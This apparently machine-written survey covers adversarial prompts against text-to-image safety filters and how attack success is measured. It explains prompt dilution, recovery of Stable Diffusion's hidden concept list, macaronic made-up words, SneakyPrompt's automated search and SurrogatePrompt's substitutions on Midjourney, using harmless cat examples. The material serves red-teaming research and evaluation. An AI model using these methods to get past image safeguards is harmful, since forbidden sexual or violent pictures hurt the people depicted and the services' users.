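# Adversarial prompts against text-to-image safety filters, and why the test prompts must keep changing

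## How image generators are filtered and how attacks on them are counted

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or one of OpenAI's DALL·E series, is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The companies behind these models forbid certain pictures, mainly sexual, violent and hateful ones, and enforce the ban with safety filters. A safety filter is any component that blocks or alters a request or a picture because it breaks the rules of use. Since 2022, researchers and abusers have kept finding prompts that produce forbidden pictures anyway, and the companies have kept closing the gaps they learn about. Some attackers are trying to help the companies through red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before others do.

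### From prompt to picture

An image model works from an embedding of the prompt, a list of numbers that represents the text. A component called a text encoder produces these embeddings, and texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together, so "a cat on a sofa" lands near "a kitten on a couch" even though the two share no nouns.

Many early models used CLIP as the encoder. According to *oboro* (2025), CLIP's developers trained it on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts so that a picture and its description land near each other in one shared space. A program can therefore compare a sentence with a picture by comparing two lists of numbers, which is useful for filtering as well as for drawing. CLIP handles complicated syntax poorly, so developers have moved to other encoders. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces a shift from CLIP to a larger text model called T5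 and most recently to the kind of language model that powers chatbots.

The embedding then guides the image model, which is either a diffusion model or an autoregressive model. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step until a picture remains. An autoregressive model predicts the picture piece by piece, basing each piece on those before it, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies current examples of both. OpenAI (2025) describes DALL·E as a diffusion model and GPT-4o's built-in image generator as an autoregressive one.

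Both kinds of generator use randomness, either in the starting noise or in the sampling of each piece. The same prompt therefore gives a different picture every time, and a prompt that fails twice may succeed on the third try. The number of successful attacks counted thus depends on how many times each prompt is tried.

### Where a filter can sit

Filtering the prompt takes the least compute because it happens before an image is generated, but a prompt filter cannot check the image itself. The simplest kind is a keyword list, which rejects any prompt containing a banned word. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) gives "bloody" as an example. The list matches only spelling, so it lets synonyms through and blocks a request for a Bloody Mary. Blocking a request that the rules allow is called over-refusal. A text classifier, a model trained on labelled prompts, assesses the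 whole sentence instead. But *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) points out that classifiers generalise poorly to risky content missing from their training data and adapt badly when the rules change.

A filter can also check a prompt's embedding. Latent Guard, one of the systems surveyed in *PromptGuard* (2025), classifies embeddings and lets through only those it classifies as safe. Other filters block every embedding within a set distance of a forbidden phrase. Swapping in a synonym does little to evade these filters, because synonyms have similar embeddings. However, it is still unknown at this stage what the image model will do with the embedding. A prompt's embedding can be far from that of every forbidden phrase and still produce a forbidden picture, because image models add things that nobody asked for.

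Safety measures inside the image model can change what it generates instead of making a yes-or-no decision. Concept erasure changes the model's parameters so that it no longer produces a given subject. Safety guidance leaves the parameters unchanged and steers each picture away from forbidden content during generation. According to *When Safety Collides* (2026), erasure can also spoil harmless pictures, and guidance methods typically either handle one category of harm or combine the keywords for several, ignoring how the categories interact. These methods also don't check the result, so failed steering goes undetected at this stage.

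A filter can also check the finished picture. It can judge the picture without the prompt, so the check does not depend on how the prompt is worded. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) describes the filter that came with Stable Diffusion, which computes the picture's CLIP embedding and compares it with stored embeddings of 17 forbidden concepts. The comparison uses cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If the picture's embedding is too close to any of the 17, the user gets a black square. A picture of a subject far from all 17 passes, however objectionable it is. An image check also happens only after the service has paid for making the picture.

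Services usually chain several filters. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, write a common arrangement as follows, with $F$ for the prompt filter, $G$ for the image model, $H$ for the image check, and 1 for "breaks the rules":

$$T(x) = \begin{cases} \text{blocked} & \text{if } F(x)=1 \\ \text{blocked} & \text{if } F(x)=0 \text{ and } H(G(x))=1 \\ G(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how much the second check adds. OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and got 3,112 pictures, of which 685 broke the rules. The prompt check would have caught 77.2% of those 685, the image check 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%. The checks overlap a lot, but the image check caught 129 pictures that the prompt check missed, and the prompt check caught 60 that the image check missed, while 27 got past both.

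Prompt filters share a weakness that better training only partly removes. The filter and the image model receive the same words, but the filter's job is to reach a verdict and the image model's job is to draw, and they commonly use different text encoders. They can therefore interpret the same prompt differently. Li and colleagues call this the filter-generator discrepancy. If $A_F(x,c)$ stands for how recognisable a concept $c$ is to the filter in prompt $x$, and $A_G(x,c)$ for how recognisable it is to the image model, then an attacker wants a reworded prompt $x'$ with

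$$A_F(x',c) \ll A_F(x,c) \quad \text{and} \quad A_G(x',c) \approx A_G(x,c).$$

An adversarial prompt makes a concept harder for the filter to detect, while the image model responds to it as strongly as before. Nobody can observe the strength of either response directly, so attackers estimate them or use trial and error. Adding a more capable language model in front does not necessarily remove this mismatch. Villa and colleagues found one in DALL·E 3, where a language model rewrites the prompt before the image is made. A filter that checks only the image avoids this problem, but it misjudges some images.

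### Kinds of prompt and kinds of attacker

An implicitly adversarial prompt reads as harmless but produces a forbidden picture, whether or not the user meant it to. Suppose a service forbids pictures of cats. The explicit prompt "a cat on a windowsill" is blocked by any filter that lists the word "cat". But if a user asks for a farmhouse kitchen with a saucer of milk on the floor, the model may put a cat beside the saucer because it learned from thousands of such scenes. That prompt contains no forbidden word, and a filter that blocked "milk" would reject many harmless requests.

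A machine-optimised prompt comes from a program that tries many variations and keeps whatever works. The result may be gibberish to a human reader. For example, Yang and colleagues added a filter against cats and dogs to DALL·E 2, and their search program found made-up words that passed the filter and still produced recognisable images of these animals.

Their definition requires an adversarial prompt to get past the filter and to produce a picture that shows much the same thing as the blocked prompt would have. A rewording that passes the filter but produces an unrelated picture, such as a bowl of fruit, is a failure. Studies that report only how often prompts pass the filter (the bypass rate) measure only the first condition.

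Attackers also differ in what they have access to. In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the model's internal parameters to calculate which change to the prompt would bring the picture closer to what they want. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the output, either a picture or a refusal, as does anyone with an account on a commercial service. Searching for a prompt that works this way costs money, since services often charge per request, and a long run of refused requests may attract the company's attention.

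An attacker can get around that by working offline on a public model that resembles the target, then trying the finished prompts on the real one. Transfer means that a prompt succeeds on a system other than the one where the attacker found it. SneakyPrompt combines both approaches by querying the real service but using a public CLIP encoder as a stand-in for the hidden one. Li and colleagues caution that prompts tuned to a single stand-in tend to exploit its quirks and then fail elsewhere.

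### Counting successes

The usual summary of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produce a forbidden picture. "Attempts" is ambiguous. Take $N$ prompts with $K$ pictures requested for each, and let $J(x_{ij})$ be 1 if picture $j$ from prompt $i$ breaks the rules and 0 if it doesn't or if the service blocked it. Then there are at least two rates:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} J(x_{ij}) \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j} J(x_{ij})$$

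The image-level rate is the fraction of pictures that are successes. The prompt-level rate is the fraction of prompts with at least one success among their $K$ pictures, so it is never lower than the image-level rate.

If each picture has an independent 5% chance of breaking the rules, a prompt tried three times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. On the same system, the probability rises to 40% with ten tries and 92% with fifty.

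The 14% figure also depends on every prompt having the same 5% chance of working on each try. If 5 prompts in 100 always work and the other 95 never do, the image-level rate is still 5%, but the prompt-level rate is also 5%, however many tries each prompt gets. Real prompt sets fall between these two cases, so converting one rate into the other requires the results for each prompt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, saw this effect in chatbots, where successes are counted the same way. As they increased the randomness of a model's answers, the average success rate of a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries kept rising, because more requests had gone from practically no chance of success to a small one.

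In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) request three pictures per prompt from an image generator and count the prompt as a success if at least one picture succeeds. When they rescored a single run of an earlier attack, the success rate was 6.7% by prompt but 2.9% by image. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter rule and counts a request only if every attempt succeeds. In the example of three draws with a 5% chance of success each, that rule would count about one prompt in 8,000.

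Which rate to use depends on the question. A patient abuser needs only one success, so the prompt-level rate with many tries is relevant to that threat. A company that wants to know how many bad pictures reach its users should count pictures. Comparing rates that were counted differently can mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one chatbot attack scored 89% with 392 tries per request, while its rival scored 31% with one try. A request with a 1% chance per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

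The failure rate also depends on the denominator. The 27 pictures that got past both of OpenAI's checks are 3.9% of the rule-breaking pictures but only 0.9% of all pictures generated. In the product's "thinking" mode, the checks missed 12.5% of the rule-breaking pictures, but the model produced far fewer of them, so only 0.8% of all pictures got through.

All of these formulas contain $J$, the judge: the person or classifier that decides whether a picture breaks the rules. Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes go straight into the ASR. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of real violations that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of harmless pictures that it wrongly flags, then Chouldechova and colleagues show that for single attempts the expected result is

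$$E[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

If a well-defended system has a true rate of 1%, and the judge recognises 90% of violations but wrongly flags 5% of harmless pictures, the measured ASR will be about 5.9%, and most of the recorded successes will be harmless pictures. False alarms matter most where real successes are rare. Generating several pictures per prompt makes the problem worse. With three pictures per prompt and independent errors, the same judge would record a success for about 14% of prompts that produced only harmless pictures.

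Changing the judge can reverse a conclusion. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on chatbots. One attack scored 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model scored the content of the answers. On one target model, most of the answers the researchers reviewed only translated the request back into English. For its image tests, OpenAI uses the consensus of ten gradings by an automated judge. This should reduce random error but won't remove a mistake the judge makes every time.

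Many tests use a fixed prompt set, a published list of test prompts that does not change between tests. Even with a perfect judge and an agreed unit, a low ASR on such a set has two possible explanations. The company may have made forbidden pictures hard to get with any wording, or it may have blocked only those prompts and close variants of them. Kharlapenko and colleagues report that prompts which once worked on commercial systems often no longer do, because the companies have patched them out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, reports that 1.09% of adversarial prompts led to a forbidden picture that the checks would have let through, against 1.64% for version 2.0. The difference is not statistically significant, and OpenAI limits the findings to "a fixed adversarial test set". A low score on old prompts may mean that the system is safer, or only that the prompts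 are stale, so that their failure no longer shows how the system would fare against a new attack. Telling the two apart takes a fresh search, which means looking for new successful prompts against the current version, with a stated limit on the number of attempts.

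## 2022 and 2023: the first filters, attacked by hand and then by automatic search

### A checker with a hidden list

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public on 22 August 2022, twelve days after announcing a release for researchers only. The developers added its safety checker to the code three days before the public release and published no documentation for it. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the code how the checker operated.

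CLIP's shared space for pictures and text let the developers make the stored embedding of each of the 17 forbidden concepts from a word or short phrase, without any example pictures. Each concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. If $e(x)$ is the embedding of picture $x$, $c_i$ the stored embedding of concept $i$ and $t_i$ its threshold, the checker blacks out the picture when, for at least one concept,

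$$\cos(e(x), c_i) > t_i - a.$$

The adjustment $a$ is normally zero. If the picture is close to any of three additional "special care" concepts, $a$ becomes 0.01, which makes the checker slightly stricter.

The code contained the embeddings of all 20 concepts but not the words behind them. CLIP offers no direct way to turn an embedding back into a phrase, so Rando and colleagues guessed, as one might to recover a weak password from its scrambled form. They fed lists of common English words, swear words, body parts and popular Reddit forum names through the same CLIP model and looked for embeddings identical to the stored ones. This took about a minute on a single graphics card. After also guessing some two-word phrases, they had recovered 15 of the 17 forbidden concepts exactly and come close on the other two. After they published, someone pointed them to a little-known public file containing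 the plain list, which confirmed the result.

All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex, so the checker didn't screen for violence or gore, and Rando and colleagues easily generated both. The three special-care concepts all described children, but they only lowered the thresholds for the 17 sexual concepts, so the checker also let through violent pictures of children.

The checker was also unreliable on the subjects it did cover. Suppose the hidden list had contained the word "cat". A close-up of a cat has an embedding near that word. A picture of a crowded market with a cat asleep on a stall has an embedding that also reflects the awnings, fruit and shoppers, so it lies further from "cat", even though a viewer would notice the cat. With invented numbers, suppose the cat alone scores 0.26 against the concept, everything else scores 0.12, and the picture's score is a weighted average of the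 two. If the cat has a third of the weight, the picture scores about 0.17, which is below all of the checker's normal thresholds.

Rando and colleagues call this prompt dilution. A user adds unrelated detail to the prompt, which fills the picture with other things, so the forbidden part counts for less in the comparison. The user doesn't need to know what is on the hidden list. One hand-written diluted prompt got past the checker about half the time, but this was not a systematic test. The researchers suggested checking parts of each picture separately, or retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight.

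The checker also blocked harmless images, including 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. It blocked none when the researchers replaced Trump in the prompt with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump, and some abstract art, near one of the forbidden concepts.

### Made-up words

Stable Diffusion's checker did not examine the prompt, but OpenAI's DALL·E 2 also had prompt filters. The obvious worry with keyword lists was that misspelled words could get past them. In August 2022, Millière's *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* showed that an image model will also draw things from words that nobody has used before.

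The method depends on how a text encoder handles spelling. The encoder splits text into fragments called tokens, and a rare word becomes several of them. The training data came from the internet and included captions in many languages, so the model learned to associate pictures with fragments of German or Spanish words as well as English ones. Millière took the German, Italian, French and Spanish words for "birds", cut them up and joined some of the pieces into a single word. The word looks like gibberish, but DALL·E 2 drew birds when given it. Words made the same way produced butterflies, rabbits, cliffs and firefighters. They also worked inside ordinary English sentences, so a user could describe a whole scene and disguise only the nouns that a blocklist might contain. Millière calls this macaronic prompting, after an old term for verse that mixes languages.

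A looser method, evocative prompting, uses invented words that resemble a familiar type of word. Fake Latin species names produced plants and animals, and fake German place names produced villages with German-style roofs. Millière considers this method less of a threat because it gives much less control over the subject of the image.

Some of the made-up words also worked on DALL-E mini, which has a different architecture, training data and way of splitting words. One word that produced butterflies on DALL·E 2 produced mushrooms on DALL-E mini, while another produced butterflies on both. Millière speculates that larger models may be more vulnerable because they learn stronger associations between word fragments and pictures.

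The subjects were all harmless, and Millière reports sample pictures without a success rate, so the work showed that a way around keyword lists existed but didn't measure how often it worked. Lengthening the lists wouldn't help much, because the supply of new words is practically unlimited. Millière suggests checking the finished picture with a classifier. A stricter filter could reject any prompt containing a word missing from a large multilingual dictionary, which would stop made-up words but also block many proper names and misspelled words.

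### SneakyPrompt

Until 2023, people had to search by hand for prompts that got past a filter. SneakyPrompt automated that search. It looks for prompts that get past the filter and still produce a picture with the intended meaning, and it tries to find them in few requests.

These aims conflict. The closer a picture comes to the forbidden subject, the more likely an image filter is to catch it.

Suppose a filter forbids cats and blocks the prompt "a cat on a windowsill". To choose which word to replace, the program checks the prompt against a list of forbidden words. If it finds none, it deletes each word in turn to see which deletion most lowers a text classifier's score. It then replaces "cat" with three tokens from CLIP's vocabulary. Limiting the tokens to ten characters leaves 29,127 of them, so "cat" has about 25 trillion possible replacements.

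The program sends the new prompt to the service. If a picture comes back, the program measures how similar the picture's CLIP embedding is to the embedding of the original words, "a cat on a windowsill". It can't compare the picture with the original picture, because the filter never let that one out. The $q$-th request then earns a reward of

$$r_q = \begin{cases} \text{similarity} & \text{if the prompt passes the filter} \\ -\dfrac{q}{10\,Q} & \text{if the filter blocks it} \end{cases}$$

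where $Q$ is the maximum number of requests, normally 60. The penalty for a blocked prompt grows from about 0.002 on the first request to 0.1 on the last, so late failures cost more.

The program uses this reward for reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which rewarded choices become more likely. A small neural network assigns a probability $P(C)$ to each combination $C$ of replacement tokens. After every request, the program adjusts the network to reduce the loss

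$$-r_q \ln P(C).$$

A positive reward makes the program more likely to choose the same tokens next time, and a penalty makes it less likely. After five blocked requests in a row, the program replaces one more word of the prompt. It stops when the similarity reaches 0.26, the rewards stop changing, it has marked 30% of the prompt for replacement, or it runs out of requests.

Yang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with simpler searches on Stable Diffusion and its own checker. Choosing tokens at random also got every prompt through, but it took an average of 1,094 requests per prompt, against 9.5 for reinforcement learning. A greedy search, which at each step adds whichever token brings the text closest to the original prompt, took 189 requests and succeeded on only 78% of prompts. A beam search, which keeps three candidates at each step instead of one, succeeded on 87% but took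 405 requests. Greedy and beam search choose tokens without feedback from the filter, which probably explains why they sometimes failed.

The gap between 1,094 and 9.5 exaggerates the benefit of the learning. The reinforcement-learning version can stop early and return its best prompt so far, whereas the simpler searches had a limit of 5,000 requests. The network also starts from scratch for each prompt, so it has only a few results to learn from.

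### Results by filter

Yang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 test prompts for forbidden pictures, which they named NSFW-200, after "not safe for work". ChatGPT also wrote 100 harmless prompts about cats and dogs, so that the researchers could treat those animals as forbidden and show examples in public. They put six filters on Stable Diffusion, one at a time, and attacked DALL·E 2 through its normal paid interface.

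| Filter | Original prompts blocked | New prompts that passed | Passed again on re-use | Average requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's own checker | 63% | 100% | 69% | 9.5 |
| Keyword list | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Text classifier | 94% | 79% | 100% | 19.7 |
| Image classifier | 75% | 100% | 72% | 17.2 |
| Image classifier using CLIP embeddings | 82% | 100% | 70% | 22.3 |
| Image classifier for cats and dogs | 81% | 99% | 59% | 17.3 |
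| DALL·E 2's own filter | 100% | 57% | 100% | 24.5 |

Stable Diffusion's own checker blocked only 63% of the original prompts, so more than a third got through without an attack. The keyword list blocked every original prompt, but attacks got past it after about two requests per prompt, much as Millière's experiments would suggest.

Of the filters on Stable Diffusion, the text classifier resisted the attacks best. It was also by far the largest, with 67 million parameters, and Yang and colleagues conclude that bigger filters are more robust. The evidence for this is thin, because only one filter was large and it was also a different kind of filter from the others. One of the two general image classifiers had about ten times as many parameters as the other, yet both let through every attack.

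SneakyPrompt attracted attention for getting 57.15% of its prompts past DALL·E 2's commercial filter without knowledge of the filter's design. Yang and colleagues also tried six earlier methods on DALL·E 2, including the prompts that Rando and colleagues had written by hand for Stable Diffusion. Five of the methods got no prompts past the filter, and the sixth got 1% past it.

The first and final versions of the paper define the 57% bypass rate differently but report the same figures. In the first version, from May 2023, Yang and colleagues divided the number of prompts that passed the filter and kept the forbidden meaning by the total number of requests. In the final version, they divided the number of prompts that passed by the total number of prompts. The later definition is more plausible, since a search that averages 24 requests per prompt could hardly succeed on 57% of its requests.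 But under that definition, the figure covers only SneakyPrompt's first aim, passing the filter, and not its second, keeping the forbidden meaning.

For the second aim, the researchers used FID, a measure that is lower when two collections of pictures are more alike. They compared the attack's pictures with more than 40,000 real forbidden photographs. For comparison, pictures that Stable Diffusion made from the original prompts with no filter scored 113, and pictures of cats and dogs scored 299. The attack on Stable Diffusion's own checker scored 132, so those pictures had kept most of their meaning. The attack on DALL·E 2 scored 187, though some of that distance may come from DALL·E 2's different drawing style. FID describes a whole collection, so it doesn't measure how many individual pictures broke the rules.

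Kharlapenko and colleagues later reproduced SneakyPrompt's results on its original local models to within a few percentage points, but when they ran it against DALL·E 3 and had people check the pictures, its success rate was 0%. The rates in this section are therefore what researchers reported for the systems of 2022 and 2023, and they are not a guide to current ones.

### Using a prompt once and using it again

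An attacker can search for a new prompt every time, which Yang and colleagues call a one-time attack. In a re-use attack, the attacker sends a prompt that has already worked, perhaps for somebody else. Re-use takes less effort, and it is the attack that matters when people share prompts online. The re-use rates in the table start from prompts that had already succeeded once, so they measure how often a successful prompt works again.

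Whether a successful prompt worked again depended on whether the filter checked text or images. Every prompt that had passed the keyword list or the text classifier passed again, because those filters check only the words and give the same result for the same words until somebody updates them. The image filters passed only 59% to 72% of re-used prompts, because Stable Diffusion starts from new random noise each time and some of the new pictures cross the filter's threshold for blocking.

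Image filters made re-use less convenient but did little to prevent it, because an attacker facing a re-use rate of 69% can try again. If every prompt had an independent 69% chance per try, three tries would get at least one picture past the checker 97% of the time.

On DALL·E 2, the prompts that had worked once passed the filter again every time. We would expect this from a filter that acts on the prompt, and researchers who later timed DALL·E 2's refusals found a blocklist. But the re-used prompts seem to have produced the intended pictures less often. On re-use, the FID score rose from 187 to 243, which is closer to the score for cats and dogs than to the score for unfiltered forbidden pictures.

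Raising the similarity that SneakyPrompt required before it stopped searching brought Stable Diffusion's pictures closer to the forbidden subject. But fewer of the prompts got past the checker when re-used, because a picture that closely resembles the subject is more likely to trip it.

The filters' scores also suggest that these prompts were fragile. On a scale from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 blocked, the text classifier gave the original prompts an average of 0.98 and the adversarial ones an average of 0.48. For the two general image classifiers, the adversarial averages were 0.41 and 0.47. The search stops soon after a prompt's score falls below the threshold, so many of the prompts probably ended up just under it. A company that lowered its threshold slightly would block a good number of them. A new search would then aim for the new threshold, and nothing in these results suggests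 that this would be much harder.

In the first version of the SneakyPrompt paper, the attack produced nonsense words, and Yang and colleagues suggested defending against it by rejecting any word that isn't in a dictionary. They added that a future search might learn to use real words. In the final version they tested this by adding a filter against non-English words and restricting the search to the 10,000 most common English ones. SneakyPrompt still got every new prompt past Stable Diffusion's checker, though it needed about 13 requests instead of 9.5. The success rate of TextBugger, an older attack that relies largely on misspellings, fell from 100% to 36%. Millière's harsh remedy would therefore have stopped made-up words and considerably inconvenienced ordinary users, but attackers could still have combined real words in odd ways.

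The first version also discusses other defences. A filter could check each word's embedding separately, so that harmless words around a suspicious one couldn't dilute it. A company could train its filter on adversarial prompts, although attackers could then look for new ones. The company could also remove the forbidden subject from the image model's training data, but a user could still describe the subject in other terms, for example by asking for a small furry animal with whiskers and pointed ears instead of a "cat".

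Hiding the text encoder offered little protection. SneakyPrompt needs an encoder to measure similarity, but it passed the checker just as often, and in as few requests, with a different encoder from Stable Diffusion's. Using Stable Diffusion's own encoder only brought the pictures somewhat closer to the intended subject.

### Substitution on Midjourney

Midjourney was harder to study than DALL·E 2. It had no programming interface, so researchers had to work through an ordinary subscription. It had also replaced what was probably a list of banned words with an AI moderator that takes context into account. *SurrogatePrompt* (Ba, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) was the first published attack on Midjourney, and it targeted version 5.0.

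Ba and colleagues began by trying SneakyPrompt's 24 published prompts, which had worked on DALL·E 2 or Stable Diffusion. Midjourney rejected 13 outright and flagged 6 with a warning. The other 5 went through but didn't produce forbidden pictures. The researchers conclude that SneakyPrompt's strategy is of limited use against Midjourney. However, they tested only whether existing prompts transferred and did not run SneakyPrompt's search on Midjourney itself, so the result doesn't show what a fresh search would have found.

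Their own method keeps most of the blocked prompt but replaces the part that triggers the filter with a substitute that the filter treats as harmless and that leads the image model to draw much the same thing. They wrote some substitutes by hand and got others from ChatGPT and from a tool that describes pictures in words. If cats were forbidden, the substitute might be an object or activity that often appears with cats in photographs. Most of these substitutes are ordinary phrases that a person can understand, unlike SneakyPrompt's odd strings of tokens.

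Ba and colleagues attribute the attack's success to differences in how the filter and the image model learn. People label the filter's training examples as safe or unsafe, so the filter reflects human judgements about wording. The image model learns from a huge number of captioned pictures, and nobody tells it which associations are dangerous. It may therefore connect a harmless phrase with a forbidden scene when no human labeller would. This is an early account of the filter-generator discrepancy described in the previous section.

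The explanation fits the results, but the experiments don't establish it. Nobody outside Midjourney could inspect the filter or its training data, and a filter trained on too few examples of a certain kind of request would have failed in the same way. The distinction matters in practice because more examples would fix a gap in coverage but might not fix a difference in what the two components learn.

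The main test used 276 prompts for fake pictures of politicians in violent scenes. In the weapons scenario, 88% of the prompts got past the filter according to the paper, though its results for the separate methods add up to 160 of 184, or 87%. In the blood scenario, 50 of 92 prompts (54.3%) got past.

These averages combine methods with very different success rates. In the second scenario, all 12 of the handwritten prompts passed, as did 35 of the 40 that used ChatGPT's substitute, but only 3 of the 40 that used a substitute from the picture-describing tool. Without that last substitute, the rate would have been 90%. The researchers built the prompts by combining 23 descriptions of events with three kinds of violent content and four politicians, so the prompts weren't independent attempts, and a single good or bad substitute affected dozens of them.

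Prompts that passed the filter again did not always produce harmful pictures. Ba and colleagues generated 400 pictures from each of a sample of prompts that passed, 14,400 in all. An automatic classifier checked the pictures for unsafe content. Two of the researchers then checked 20 pictures from each group by hand, counting a picture only if it looked harmful and the person in it resembled the politician. In the weapons scenario, the classifier marked 81% of the pictures as unsafe, while one researcher accepted 52% and the other 51%. In the scenario with blood, the classifier marked 65% as unsafe, and the researchers accepted 27% and 31%.

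Multiplying the share of prompts that passed by the share of pictures the researchers accepted gives a rough success rate per picture of 45% in the first scenario and 16% in the second, if the sampled prompts were typical. Both rates are still high for a commercial service, but they are far below 88% and 54.3%.

Some of the prompts also worked on other services. They got past both the prompt and image filters of DreamStudio, Stability AI's online product. On DALL·E 2 they produced disturbing scenes, but without recognisable politicians. Ba and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had cleaned its training data so that the model never learned those faces, which would have limited the harm even after the filter failed.

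### How the companies responded

Rando and colleagues reported their findings to the Stable Diffusion team, who agreed that the checker was far from perfect. The team said it had hidden the list of concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit material. The researchers considered this a fair point but thought the secrecy did more harm than good. It did little to stop attackers, since anyone could recover most of the list in an afternoon, and prompt dilution worked without the list. But developers who built products on Stable Diffusion had no way of knowing that the checker ignored violence, so they had no reason to add their own check. The researchers asked companies to document their filters and keep a public register of known failures, as the software industry does for security flaws. They also argued that removing harmful pictures from the training data would probably achieve more than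 any filter on the output.

Yang and colleagues reported SneakyPrompt to OpenAI through its online portal and by email and received no reply. They spoke to Stability AI on a video call, and the company said it would like to develop stronger filters with them.

Ba and colleagues wrote to Midjourney on 31 August 2023 and to Stability AI on 25 March 2024. Midjourney thanked them and said it had taken the results "under advisement". Stability AI said it had reproduced the problem and would soon release a fix. In a later revision of their paper, Ba and colleagues report that the risks from their specific prompts were "significantly mitigated" in Midjourney version 6 and in the latest DreamStudio.

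Ba and colleagues give no success rates for those versions, and the statement covers only the prompts in the paper. An earlier update gives some reason for caution. When Midjourney moved from version 5.0 to 5.2, their prompts for nudity worked less often and gave cruder, more cartoon-like pictures. They then added a short description to the wording, and version 5.2 again produced high-quality explicit pictures.

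## 2023 and 2024: safety built into the model, and prompts optimised against it

Midjourney ran its model on its own computers and could change its filters at any time, but Stability AI had no such control over Stable Diffusion, which people downloaded and ran themselves. The safety checker was separate from the model, so users could delete it from the code. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) cites a tutorial on removing the checker "in 5 seconds", dated August 2022, the month Stable Diffusion was released.

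Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data without explicit pictures, which took 150,000 hours of graphics-card time. Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 risky prompts through it and the earlier version 1.4. A nudity detector flagged 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Users also complained that the pictures had got worse. Researchers therefore looked for ways to make the model avoid forbidden subjects that needed less computing.

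### Steering the picture as it forms

At each step, a diffusion model estimates how much of the half-finished picture is noise. Stable Diffusion makes this estimate twice, once with the prompt and once with no text, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt closely. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, added a third estimate, which uses a list of forbidden subjects as its text. If $z$ is the half-finished picture, $p$ the prompt and $s$ the forbidden list, the combined estimate is

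$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon(z) + g\,\big[\epsilon(z,p) - \epsilon(z) - \mu\,(\epsilon(z,s) - \epsilon(z))\big].$$

Here $g$ sets how closely the picture follows the prompt, and $\mu$ sets how strongly the correction pushes the picture away from the subjects on the list. $\mu$ has a separate value for each number in the estimate, and is zero wherever the prompt isn't pulling the picture towards a forbidden subject. If the list contained "cat" and a user asked for a farmhouse kitchen with a saucer of milk, the correction would ideally affect only the patch of floor where a cat was starting to form.

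Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) can be set to four strengths. The three weaker settings leave the first 7 to 15 of about 50 steps uncorrected to preserve the picture's layout. The strongest, SLD-Max, corrects from the start. Schramowski and colleagues made ten pictures for each of the 4,703 prompts in I2P, their collection of prompts from real users. Two classifiers flagged 39% of the pictures made without SLD, and 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% of those made with it, from the weakest setting to the strongest. Many of the pictures flagged at the strongest setting may have been harmless, since the researchers estimated the classifiers' false-alarm rate at about 9%.

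The worst prompts are hard to judge from these averages. The researchers also estimated the share of pictures the classifiers would flag for the worst of 25 prompts tried by a user. It was 96% without protection and still 60% with SLD-Max.

Steering a model away from a single long list of forbidden subjects is also imprecise. According to *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), weak steering leaves unsafe content in the picture, while strong steering damages harmless parts of it. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) describes a newer method that estimates how much of the forbidden concept is present at every step of generation and adjusts the correction to match.

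SLD doesn't change the model's parameters, so it doesn't solve the problem of removable filters. *Six-CD* (2024) notes that users of an open model could disable methods of this kind. Schramowski and colleagues themselves warn that somebody could reverse the steering to make the model produce mainly inappropriate pictures.

### Retraining the model without the concept

Gandikota and colleagues changed the parameters instead. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the concept and no example pictures. It starts with two copies of the model and keeps one frozen. To erase cats, the program has the other copy make a half-finished picture from the word "cat". The frozen copy then estimates the noise in that picture with and without the word, and the difference between the two estimates is what "cat" contributes. The program adjusts the trainable copy so that its own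 estimate for "cat" moves the opposite way:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(z,c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\text{old}}(z) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z,c) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(z)\big],$$

where $c$ is the concept's name and $\eta$ the strength of the erasure. After 1,000 rounds, the word "cat" steers the model away from cats with no extra code.

The result depends on which parameters the program changes. Changing only the cross-attention layers, which take the prompt as direct input, removes a concept mainly when the prompt names it. This suits the removal of an artist's style. Nudity can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so Gandikota and colleagues changed the other layers to remove it.

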